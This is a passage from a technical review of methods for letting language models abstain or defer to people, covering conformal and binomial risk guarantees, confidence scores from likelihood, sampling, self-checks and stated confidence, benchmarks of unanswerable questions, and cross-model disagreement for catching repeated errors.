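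Dong and Shinnou's algorithm omits the stopping rule. Their theorem divides $\delta$ among the cutoffs on a list fixed in advance, but the algorithm tests every score in the calibration set at the full $\delta$. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, yet the algorithm continues after a failure and returns the most permissive cutoff that passes, which would be 0.7 in the table above. Neither the theorem nor the argument for fixed-sequence testing covers that procedure. The omission did no obvious harm in their experiments. On TriviaQA with a 10% target and the exact bound, the average error rates of the seven models were between 8.6% and 9.2%. But averages over 100 splits don't show how many individual splits exceeded 10%.

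### Whether the score must be monotonic

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that fixed-sequence testing gives valid control of the error rate for any order of cutoffs fixed in advance. A good order only makes useful cutoffs more likely to pass. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on risk rising as the cutoff falls, a tendency Jung and colleagues mention when they introduce the method. If a score were pure noise, the procedure would still accept a bad cutoff at most 10% of the time, but it would usually certify no cutoff unless the model were accurate enough to answer almost everything.

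A score that isn't monotonic can reduce coverage. In the table, the bump at 0.8 prevents the developer from lowering the cutoff to 0.7 and answering 50 more questions. If the score ranked answers well, such bumps would be rarer and mostly due to chance.

Other search methods do need the risk to be monotonic in the cutoff. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that Geifman and El-Yaniv used binary search to find their cutoff, repeatedly halving the range of candidates. If the risk goes up and down as the cutoff changes, the search can discard the half that contains the solution.

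### Guarantees that hold on average

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take a different approach, based on conformal risk control, a family of methods that limit the average of some loss on new data. In their experiments, Gemini Pro gave one answer at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9. The score was the number of those ten that matched the first answer, as judged by the model itself. They choose the lowest cutoff $\lambda$ for which

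$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is now the size of the whole calibration set and $L_n(\lambda)$ is the number of wrong answers the system would give, divided by $n$. With 199 questions and a 10% target, the system may give up to 19 wrong answers.

This guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because the denominator includes deferred questions. A system that answers 60 of the 199 questions and gets 19 of them wrong meets the target, although nearly a third of its answers are wrong. The advantage is that deferred questions have zero loss, so raising the cutoff can never increase the total loss. The loss is therefore monotonic for any score, and the standard proof applies.

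The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets led to a cutoff with a true risk of 5%, and the other half to one with a risk of 15%. The average would meet the 10% target, but a developer who calibrates once would have an even chance of deploying the worse cutoff. Under a high-probability guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$, at most one calibration set in ten could lead to a risk above the target, so a team that recalibrated every month on fresh data might still expect about one bad cutoff a year.

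The stronger guarantee lowers coverage because it requires a larger safety margin. With 500 calibration questions, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points for the conformal rule and 4.8 for Hoeffding's bound at 90% confidence. Markov's inequality is a quick way to turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one, but it is nearly useless here. With a 10% target and 90% confidence, it guarantees only that the risk will stay below 100%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested methods that use upper confidence bounds, including one close to the exact binomial bound.

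Three papers from 2026 apply conformal methods to the error rate among accepted answers, which is not monotonic. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard algorithm can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses. His guarantee depends on how stable the chosen cutoff is. Let $K$ be the largest number of places the cutoff moves in the ranking of scores when we remove one example from the data. Then

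$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

If $n$ is 500, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the cutoff moves by five places on average, the correction is 1.8 percentage points. The developer can estimate $E[K]$ by resampling the calibration data, and should then aim for a slightly stricter target. The correction should be small when the score ranks answers well, so in this method a poor ranking weakens the guarantee and also reduces coverage.

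*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers any bounded loss on a finite list of cutoffs. It shows that the risk can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. It also proves that the standard selection rule cannot avoid this excess without further assumptions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Both guarantees control an average over calibration sets, so a developer who will calibrate only once has more reason to use the binomial test.

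### Too few labels

The binomial test needs a minimum number of accepted answers even if the model makes no mistakes. At 90% confidence, certifying a risk of at most 10% takes 22 accepted answers without an error. A 5% limit takes 45 and a 1% limit takes 230. Any errors raise these numbers quickly.

Shen measured the effect with eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Shen used 200 calibration questions for each of two tasks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). At 95% confidence, the procedure certified a cutoff for only three of the 22 pairs of model and task when the risk target was 20%, and for none when it was 10%.

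| Certified at 20% risk | Coverage on test questions | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The larger Qwen model made errors on about 8% of the ARC questions, so its true risk was probably below 10% with almost no deferral. But 200 questions were too few to prove it, because a single test at 95% confidence allows at most 12 errors in 200 accepted answers, or 6%. Shen also divided the 5% failure probability among all the confidence levels a model used, about 20 on average. With 20 levels, the limit drops to 8 errors. Fixed-sequence testing would have avoided this division, but a model with an observed error rate of 8% would still need roughly 600 accepted answers to pass.

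Failing to get a certificate is weak evidence against a model. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly, well within the 20% error limit without deferring any, but received no certificate. The models tested were small and the scores were based on stated confidence, so the results are little evidence of how often a stronger model, or a score based on sampled answers, would pass. The statistical limits of certifying with 200 labels still apply to any model.

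When labels are few and certificates are rare, the certificates may also be unreliable. If no cutoff passes, the system defers everything and makes no errors, so this outcome counts as a success under the guarantee. With $\delta = 0.1$, bad cutoffs may pass in up to 10% of calibration sets, and if only 14% of sets yield a certificate, most of the certificates could be bad. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Dong and Shinnou. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, a cutoff passed the exact bound for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%, above the target. A developer whose system passes only after several attempts with new calibration data should be suspicious of the result.

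The proofs also assume that the calibration labels are correct, but a program often assigns the labels for free text. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked three automatic ways of matching answers to a key on 100 questions from Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with long answers. Two methods based on shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. The third, which asked the language model to rate the similarity and applied a suitable threshold, made 4. They estimate that even with this method, the measured error rate could be up to five percentage points below the true one, a gap as large as a 5% risk target.

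### When the questions change

Every guarantee described so far assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Shen took cutoffs chosen on ARC with a 20% risk target and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong. Recalibrating the confidence scores for each task reduced the excess for Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but left Llama's at about 30, because Llama's confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

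A milder change may do no harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from one set of chatbots and tested on replies from others, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. A developer can't tell in advance from either result whether a particular change is mild, so it is safer to label a fresh sample of current questions from time to time and repeat the test.

### When groups differ

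A cutoff can meet its target overall and miss it badly for some users. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) studies this with news articles in 16 African languages. It uses a classifier based on word and letter counts rather than a language model, but the calibration step uses only the classifier's probabilities and would work the same way for either. For each article, the system lists every topic whose probability passes a cutoff. If the list has only one topic, the system assigns it automatically. Otherwise, it defers to a person. The target is for the list to contain the right topic 90% of the time, which keeps wrong automatic labels to at most 10% of all articles.

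With one cutoff for all languages, the lists contained the right topic 90.2% of the time overall, but 77.5% of the time for Somali and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. With a separate cutoff for each language, the rate was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. The share of articles sent to a person changed by different amounts across languages. For Somali, it rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, while the accuracy of the automatic labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%.

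Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. With only 20, the lists contained the right topic about 90% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between random splits was 6 percentage points, so a single deployment could easily achieve only 84%. With 200 examples, the standard deviation fell to 2 points. An average guarantee is weak in practice because it allows this variation between deployments. A separate binomial certificate for each language would probably need more labels than they recommend.

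Their tests on tweets also show that a model can meet a limit on errors over all traffic even when most of its automatic labels are wrong. The model had never seen Oromo in training. With the shared cutoff, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets automatically, and only 33.8% of those labels were right, about the same as guessing among three options. Yet wrong automatic labels made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, below the 10% limit. A limit on selective risk, applied to Oromo separately, would have ruled out such a high error rate among the automatic labels.

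### What the target means for one answer

Even a limit on selective risk applies only to the average error rate over all the answers a system accepts. Suppose a system accepts 950 answers about opening hours and 50 about drug doses. If 2% of the answers about hours and 60% of the answers about doses are wrong, the system makes 49 errors in 1,000 answers, a selective risk of 4.9%. It can pass a test for a 10% target even though most of its answers about doses are wrong.

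A risk target can also conflict with Chow's rule, which considers each answer separately. In the table of cutoffs above, moving from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 30 answers, 4 of them wrong. The error rate among all accepted answers would be 6.9%, so with a larger calibration set and the same error rate, 0.8 would pass the 10% test. But if each error costs 10 euros and each review costs 1, accepting those 30 answers costs 40 euros, while having a person check them costs 30. The accurate answers at the top of the ranking lower the overall error rate, so the target can allow answers that would be cheaper to defer.

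Separate tests for narrower groups, such as questions about doses, bring the guarantee closer to one for each individual question. Each group then needs its own labeled data, with at least 22 accepted answers for a 10% target and usually many more. A question unlike any in the calibration set belongs to no labeled group, so the developer has only the model's score and assumptions about how that score relates to the chance of being right.

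## Tests with answer keys: sampled answers against confidence scores

A developer must choose a score before setting a cutoff. Answer spread requires several answers per question, so it takes more compute than at least four alternatives. Answer likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model outputs when prompted for its confidence. In a self-check, the model is prompted to evaluate whether its own answer is right, and the score is usually the probability it assigns to the word "True". The prompt can also allow the model to refuse, but this gives the developer no score and therefore no cutoff to set.

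| Method | What the developer needs | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Word probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, or 2 if asked separately |
| Self-check | Probability of "True" | 2 |
| The model's own refusal | Text only | 1 |
| Answer spread, ten samples | Text only | 11, with a separate best answer |

Some calls take more compute than others. A self-check produces a single word, but when a model reasons at length, each sample requires another full chain of reasoning. Free-text answers may also need a second model to group them by meaning.

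### Likelihood against repetition

Cole and colleagues compared several of these scores in 2023, using the largest version of PaLM. They took clear questions from TriviaQA and from the part of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, that human raters had marked as unambiguous. They also used AmbigQA, in which about half the questions have several readings, and SituatedQA, whose questions depend on an unstated time or place. For these last two sets, half of the examples in the prompt restated the question more precisely before answering, to encourage the model to do the same.

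The main sampling score was repetition, the share of ten samples that match the answer given at temperature zero. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as right if it fitted any of the readings. The table gives each score's AUROC and the largest share of questions the system could answer while getting at least 80% of those answers right.

| Questions | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition | Coverage at 80% accuracy, likelihood | Coverage at 80% accuracy, repetition |
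|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (clear) | 0.843 | 0.830 | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.844 | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.821 | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| SituatedQA, time | 0.757 | 0.797 | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| SituatedQA, place | 0.759 | 0.800 | 10.4% | 13.7% |

On clear questions, taking ten samples barely improved on likelihood. On ambiguous ones, repetition did much better, probably because the likelihood of one text omits the other texts that lead to the same answer. Suppose a model restates a question in five different ways, each with a probability of 0.2, then always answers "France". Each text has a likelihood of at most 0.2, although the model is certain to answer "France". The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every text that ends in it, and there are far too many possible texts to add up. Sampling estimates the sum by counting final answers.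 Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the longer restatements made likelihood harder to use, so part of repetition's advantage may come from the way they prompted the model.

Further training to follow instructions widened the gap. With Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained this way, coverage at 80% accuracy on AmbigQA was 27.3% with likelihood and 52.9% with repetition. On the clear questions, coverage was still nearly the same, at 70.7% with likelihood and 71.2% with repetition.

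In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found a large advantage for sampling with sentence-length answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over ungrouped wordings and 0.70 for a self-check. These figures are also historical, because the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models tested are now old.

### Asking the model to check its answer

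The self-check did badly in the PaLM experiments. On clear questions from Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.712, and the model could reach 80% accuracy with it by answering only 9.0% of them. The check was much less useful than repetition, even though it required one more call because Cole and colleagues gave the model its ten sampled answers as context.

Later models can do better, though not reliably. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each model assigned a likelihood to the text of each option instead of writing an answer. Phalod calculated this likelihood in two ways, by adding up the log-probabilities of the words and by averaging them. The model then checked the option with the highest average. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

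| Score | AUROC, ARC | Error at 80% coverage, ARC | Error at 50% coverage, ARC | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Error at 50% coverage, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.593 | 39.2% |
| Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 0.742 | 25.7% |
| Self-check | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 0.667 | 35.1% |

The self-check easily beats averaged likelihood on ARC, but averaged likelihood is barely better than chance there. Summed likelihood is a stronger baseline and needs no second call to the model. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood is clearly better than the self-check, perhaps because a model that has learned a common misconception will also judge it correct when checking its answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm it.

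On ARC, the self-check has a much higher AUROC than summed likelihood but makes more errors at 80% coverage, probably because the two scores ranked different answers. Summed likelihood ranked the options it had chosen itself, and at 80% coverage it had already got 61.2% of all the questions right. The self-check ranked options chosen by averaged likelihood, which got only 60.2% right with every question answered. The self-check was therefore better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it had fewer right answers to start with. The comparison doesn't show how well it ranks the options with the highest summed likelihood, which a developer would want to know.

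The self-check was harmful for some models. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. Changing the wording of the check to ask Qwen 2.5 1.5B to "audit" the answer raised its AUROC on the same questions from 0.548 to 0.620. The poor results for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on ARC are harder to interpret, because the model got only 27.8% of the questions right, close to guessing among four options, and the format didn't let it reason before answering, as it had been trained to do.

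### Stated confidence and announced rewards

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on it by telling the model how its response would be scored. They prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score, and offer one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The model itself either answers or abstains, in a single call.

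The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. For comparison, they ranked answers by stated confidence and chose a cutoff that gave the same coverage. Whenever a model refused, they made it give a best guess, which showed whether the refusal had prevented an error.

| Model | Coverage | Error rate, cutoff on stated confidence | Error rate, announced rewards |
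|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The new prompt helped Llama, the oldest and weakest model, made little difference to Gemini, and did slightly worse than a plain cutoff for GPT-5 mini. The paper's headline figure is a 28.7% improvement in the quality of abstention, defined as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That figure is the average of the changes for GPT-5 mini (about −8%), Gemini (about +16%) and Llama (about +78%), so most of it comes from Llama.

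The models also didn't follow the cutoff that the rewards imply. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - (1-p)$ points on average, so answering beats the 0.4 points for refusing only when $p$ is above 0.7. GPT-5 mini got 64.5% of its answers right, for an average of 0.29 points per answer. It would have scored more by refusing every question, and so would the other two models. Zong and colleagues found that the models responded far more to the reward for refusing than to the penalty for an error. Telling a model the rewards can make it more cautious, but the developer still has to measure the cutoff it uses.

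With Llama 3, the researchers could also test answer likelihood, averaged over the words of the answer. At the same coverage, this measure gave an error rate of 60.5%, slightly worse than the 57.1% for stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found the opposite order with multiple-choice questions. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. The difference in format may explain the conflicting results, because a multiple-choice answer is a single digit whose probability isn't split among many wordings.

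### Leaving the decision to the model

If a model knows when it is unsure, the simplest method is to let it refuse. Cole and colleagues tried this with PaLM by changing two of the six example answers in the prompt to "Unknown". On AmbigQA, the model answered 95.2% of the questions and got 45.7% of those right, hardly better than the 44.8% it got right when it answered everything. On clear questions it refused more often, answering 73.0% with an accuracy of 60.4%. (The paper says that repetition could have answered 86.1% of these at 80% accuracy, but that would require 69% of all the answers to be right, and only 51.7% were.)

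The same instruction can affect newer models very differently. When Zong and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini answered 70.4% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% and Llama answered 0.2%. Gemini's error rate with this instruction was 32.5%, within the margin of error of its rates with announced rewards and with a cutoff on stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether refusals depend on confidence or on something simpler, such as the question's topic. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. When they asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them, and the probabilities from the first round predicted which ones. In a statistical model with several predictors, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was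 equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma 3's internal activity while it processed a question, adding or subtracting the difference they had recorded between confident and unconfident answers. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of the questions, and pushing toward high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. This pattern of activity therefore affects abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in an answer. The researchers chose their examples by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of abstaining, so the pattern might partly encode a preference for the "abstain" option itself.

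Even if confidence drives refusals, the model may use it inefficiently. When GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose by only about five points, to 69.1%. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's probabilities on a separate set of questions. If the probabilities ranked the 1,000 test answers equally well, an external cutoff could have kept the same share of answers, 43.4%, with at least 81% of them correct. A developer with access to the probabilities would do better to apply a cutoff in code than to rely on the model to abstain.

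Telling a model which confidence cutoff to use didn't solve the problem. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, for values of T from 0 to 100. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a T of about 46. Gemma 3 abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80. It abstained reliably only after the researchers reworded the prompt.

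### Questions that nobody could answer

Most of the tests above use questions that have a right answer, but *AbstentionBench* covers over 35,000 questions without one, drawn from 20 datasets. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask about recent events, or depend on personal opinion. The researchers made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

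The benchmark measures how often a model abstains when it should. Scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect. Training models to reason at length lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average, and these models often invented the missing information. Some gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

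In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 series. They removed the most informative fact from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Larger models and step-by-step prompts brought little improvement. Turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode slightly reduced abstention, which agrees with the earlier finding about reasoning.

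Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the Qwen models' answers. They judged that a clinician would abstain in 38 of 49 cases with a missing fact. The models abstained in 5 of those 38 cases, and in 2 of the 11 where a clinician could have answered. The researchers conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, since 5 of their 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. But abstention was appropriate in 78% of the cases, so abstaining at random would have done about as well. The basic prompt may also have discouraged abstention, because it asked the models to do their best to select the correct answer.

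The models' probabilities did reflect uncertainty. Machcha and colleagues measured it by the number of options a conformal method had to keep to include the right one 90% of the time. These sets of options grew only slightly when a key fact was missing and much more when abstaining was one of the options. Some of the second increase may have occurred simply because there was one more option to include.

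Sampling might catch some unanswerable questions that a model fails to refuse. For example, a question might ask for a dog's dose of a drug without giving the dog's weight. If the model assumes a different weight in each sample, the doses will vary, and a cutoff on answer spread can block the response. The cutoff won't work if the model assumes the same weight every time.

### Why the rankings differ

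Answer length matters because a free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and its likelihood covers only one of them. Multiple-choice answers given as a digit don't have this problem, so results from multiple-choice tests probably understate the value of sampling for free text.

The grading method can also change which score ranks higher. Cole and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stricter rule, under which an answer had to fit the model's chosen reading of the question. For the time-dependent questions, coverage at 80% accuracy with repetition fell from 13.5% to 2.4%, just below the 3.0% for likelihood. They also used exact matching to compare samples and to grade answers. If a model alternates between "New York" and "New York City", its repetition score falls and the grader may mark a right answer wrong, which makes repetition look like a better predictor of error than it is.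 For long answers, the grader is often another model. The one that identifies refusals in *AbstentionBench* matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between systems may come from the grader.

AUROC can be misleading because it ignores how accurate the model is. On AmbigQA, repetition had almost the same AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM (0.814) as for the 540-billion-parameter version (0.821). But the small model got only 14.8% of the questions right, and it could answer 0.4% of them at 80% accuracy, compared with 26.2% for the large model. When most answers are wrong, no ranking can produce high coverage at low risk. AUROC also weighs every part of the ranking, while a deployed system uses a single cutoff. For Qwen 2.5 7B on ARC, the self-check has fewer errors than summed likelihood at 50% coverage and more at 80%, so the better choice depends on how many questions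 the staff can review.

The methods also had unequal budgets, since repetition used ten samples and likelihood used only one answer. A fairer test would give each method the same number of calls, for example by averaging stated confidence over ten requests. The main comparisons in the four 2026 papers discussed here have no sampling baseline, so they show how the scores that need less compute compare with each other, but not whether sampled answers would have beaten them.

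### When the extra samples earn their cost

Sampling saves money if the human reviews it avoids would cost more than the extra model calls. With Flan-PaLM on AmbigQA, measuring confidence by repetition among sampled answers instead of by likelihood raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 25.6 points. For every 100 questions, that means about 26 fewer reviews and 1,000 more model calls, so sampling breaks even when one review costs as much as 39 calls. The table applies the same calculation to other results from Cole and colleagues.

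| Model and questions | Samples | Coverage gained over likelihood | Calls per review saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 10 | 25.6 points | 39 |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 5 | 6.9 points | 72 |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 10 | 8.8 points | 114 |
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 10 | 1.2 points | 833 |
| Flan-PaLM, Natural Questions | 10 | 0.5 points | 2,000 |

If a review costs 1 euro and a call costs 0.2 cents, a review costs as much as 500 calls. Sampling would then be worthwhile for the ambiguous questions but not for the clear ones. With PaLM on AmbigQA, three samples gave slightly lower coverage than likelihood (16.7% against 17.4%), and five gave most of the improvement that ten did. Going from five to ten saved about two more reviews per 100 questions and took 500 more calls.

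The calculation assumes that the developer accepts 80% accuracy. About five of the 26 extra answers in the Flan-PaLM example would be wrong, and if those errors are expensive, reviewing all 26 may be cheaper. The coverage figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the cutoff that works best on the test questions themselves.

The break-even prices apply only to old models and to sampling compared with likelihood. A developer whose provider doesn't release word probabilities would need to compare sampling with the model's stated confidence instead. A few hundred labelled questions from the actual application are enough for a rough answer. The developer can score the same answers both ways, find the coverage each score allows at the target accuracy, and divide the extra calls by the reviews saved.

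## Tests of repeated errors, and attempts to repair them

Answer spread can expose an error only if the model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia. Its majority share is 1.0 and its entropy is zero, the same as if it had answered "Canberra" ten times. A cutoff on spread must therefore accept both or defer both. Any cutoff that doesn't defer everything accepts every unanimous answer, so the error rate among unanimous answers is usually the lowest a developer can reach by moving the cutoff.

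### How often models repeat an error

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets "nearly half" of the unanimous answers are wrong. It doesn't name the datasets, but readers can calculate error rates from its results for Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the questions with unanimous answers, the paper gives AUPR, a measure of ranking quality. When a score is the same for every question, as semantic entropy is here, AUPR equals the share of right answers. Subtracting it from 100% gives the error rate.

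| Model and questions | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% |

Only the figure in the first row is close to half. In their test with five short answers, Arana and colleagues used larger commercial models and found a rate of 9.5%. The rate depends heavily on the model and the difficulty of the questions, and none of these tests included the strongest current models.

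A developer also needs to know what share of all errors are unanimous, which can differ greatly from the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. Arana and colleagues' models gave 101 wrong answers, of which 40 were unanimous. A cutoff on spread could not catch those 40, about 40% of the errors, even though fewer than one in ten unanimous answers was wrong. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found a lower share. When they ran Llama 3 8B ten times on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, about 12% of its wrong answers were identical in every run. That count probably leaves out errors that the model repeated in different words, which would also have zero semantic entropy.

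Some unanimous errors happen by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.8, five samples will all agree on it 33% of the time, but ten samples will do so only 11% of the time. Drawing more samples can therefore expose some unanimous errors, but not those that the model makes nearly every time.

Other apparent errors come from the grading. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 62 responses that an exact-match program had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so the result isn't an estimate of the program's overall error rate. A correct answer missing from the answer key will look like a repeated error if the model gives it every time.

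### Using the scores behind the probabilities

Ma and colleagues try to distinguish correct unanimous answers from wrong ones using information the model has already computed. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so two words with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two words with logits of 5 and 3. Earlier studies found that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data, so their overall size, which the conversion discards, may indicate how well the model knows a subject.

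Their score, semantic energy, replaces the probabilities with logits. For a group of answers $C$ with the same meaning, out of $n$ samples, it is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} \bar{z}_i$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the average logit of the words in answer $i$. A lower value means more confidence. Even when all the answers agree, semantic energy varies from question to question.

On the unanimous questions, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy, which can't rank them. Even at 0.67, a wrong answer is scored as more reliable than a right one about a third of the time. Over all questions, semantic energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's.

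The comparison doesn't show that logits are better than probabilities, because semantic entropy was the only baseline. Plain answer likelihood also varies among unanimous questions and might have separated them as well. The theory also has a gap, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the usual training loss, unchanged, so that loss doesn't determine the logits' absolute level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of side effects of training.

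The method needs no extra samples or training labels, but it needs the logits, which a developer can normally get only by running an open model.

### Asking other models

A different model may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of several others, using only the text. They rate the similarity of each pair of answers and compute

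$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers}$$

$$\text{total disagreement} = 1 - \text{average similarity to the other models' answers}$$

The difference between the two is the cross-model disagreement. They call self-disagreement aleatoric and cross-model disagreement epistemic. The label "aleatoric" is questionable, because a model also often disagrees with itself when it lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

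Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and four other models always answer "Canberra", "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Sydney", respectively. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, the self-disagreement is 0 and the total disagreement is 0.75, so a cutoff on total disagreement can catch the error. If all four of the others also answer "Sydney", both scores are 0 and the error goes undetected. The method can also flag a correct answer. A model that always answers "Canberra" has the same total disagreement of 0.75 if only one of the other four agrees with it.

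Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. They kept the number of samples equal by comparing ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. To look for repeated errors, they pooled the tasks and took the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement. In this group, wrong answers had significantly more cross-model disagreement than right ones. This contradicts an assumption behind some methods, which save calls by consulting a second model only when the first one disagrees with itself. Those methods skip the cases where the model repeats an error.

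Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The gain was largest on HotpotQA (0.15), whose questions require combining several facts, and smaller on mathematics and TruthfulQA. Total disagreement also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The benefit at a given coverage was less reliable. When the system answered 80% of the questions, total disagreement gave higher accuracy than self-disagreement on eight of the ten tasks. On HotpotQA, for example, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. But at 90% coverage, total disagreement was better on only four tasks, equal on two and slightly worse on the other four. A developer who can defer only a tenth of the questions might gain nothing.

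The method works best when models give the same right answer but different wrong ones. Across the datasets, the AUROC of cross-model disagreement had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap in what the models got right. The method was weakest on summaries, because two models can write different summaries that are both good.

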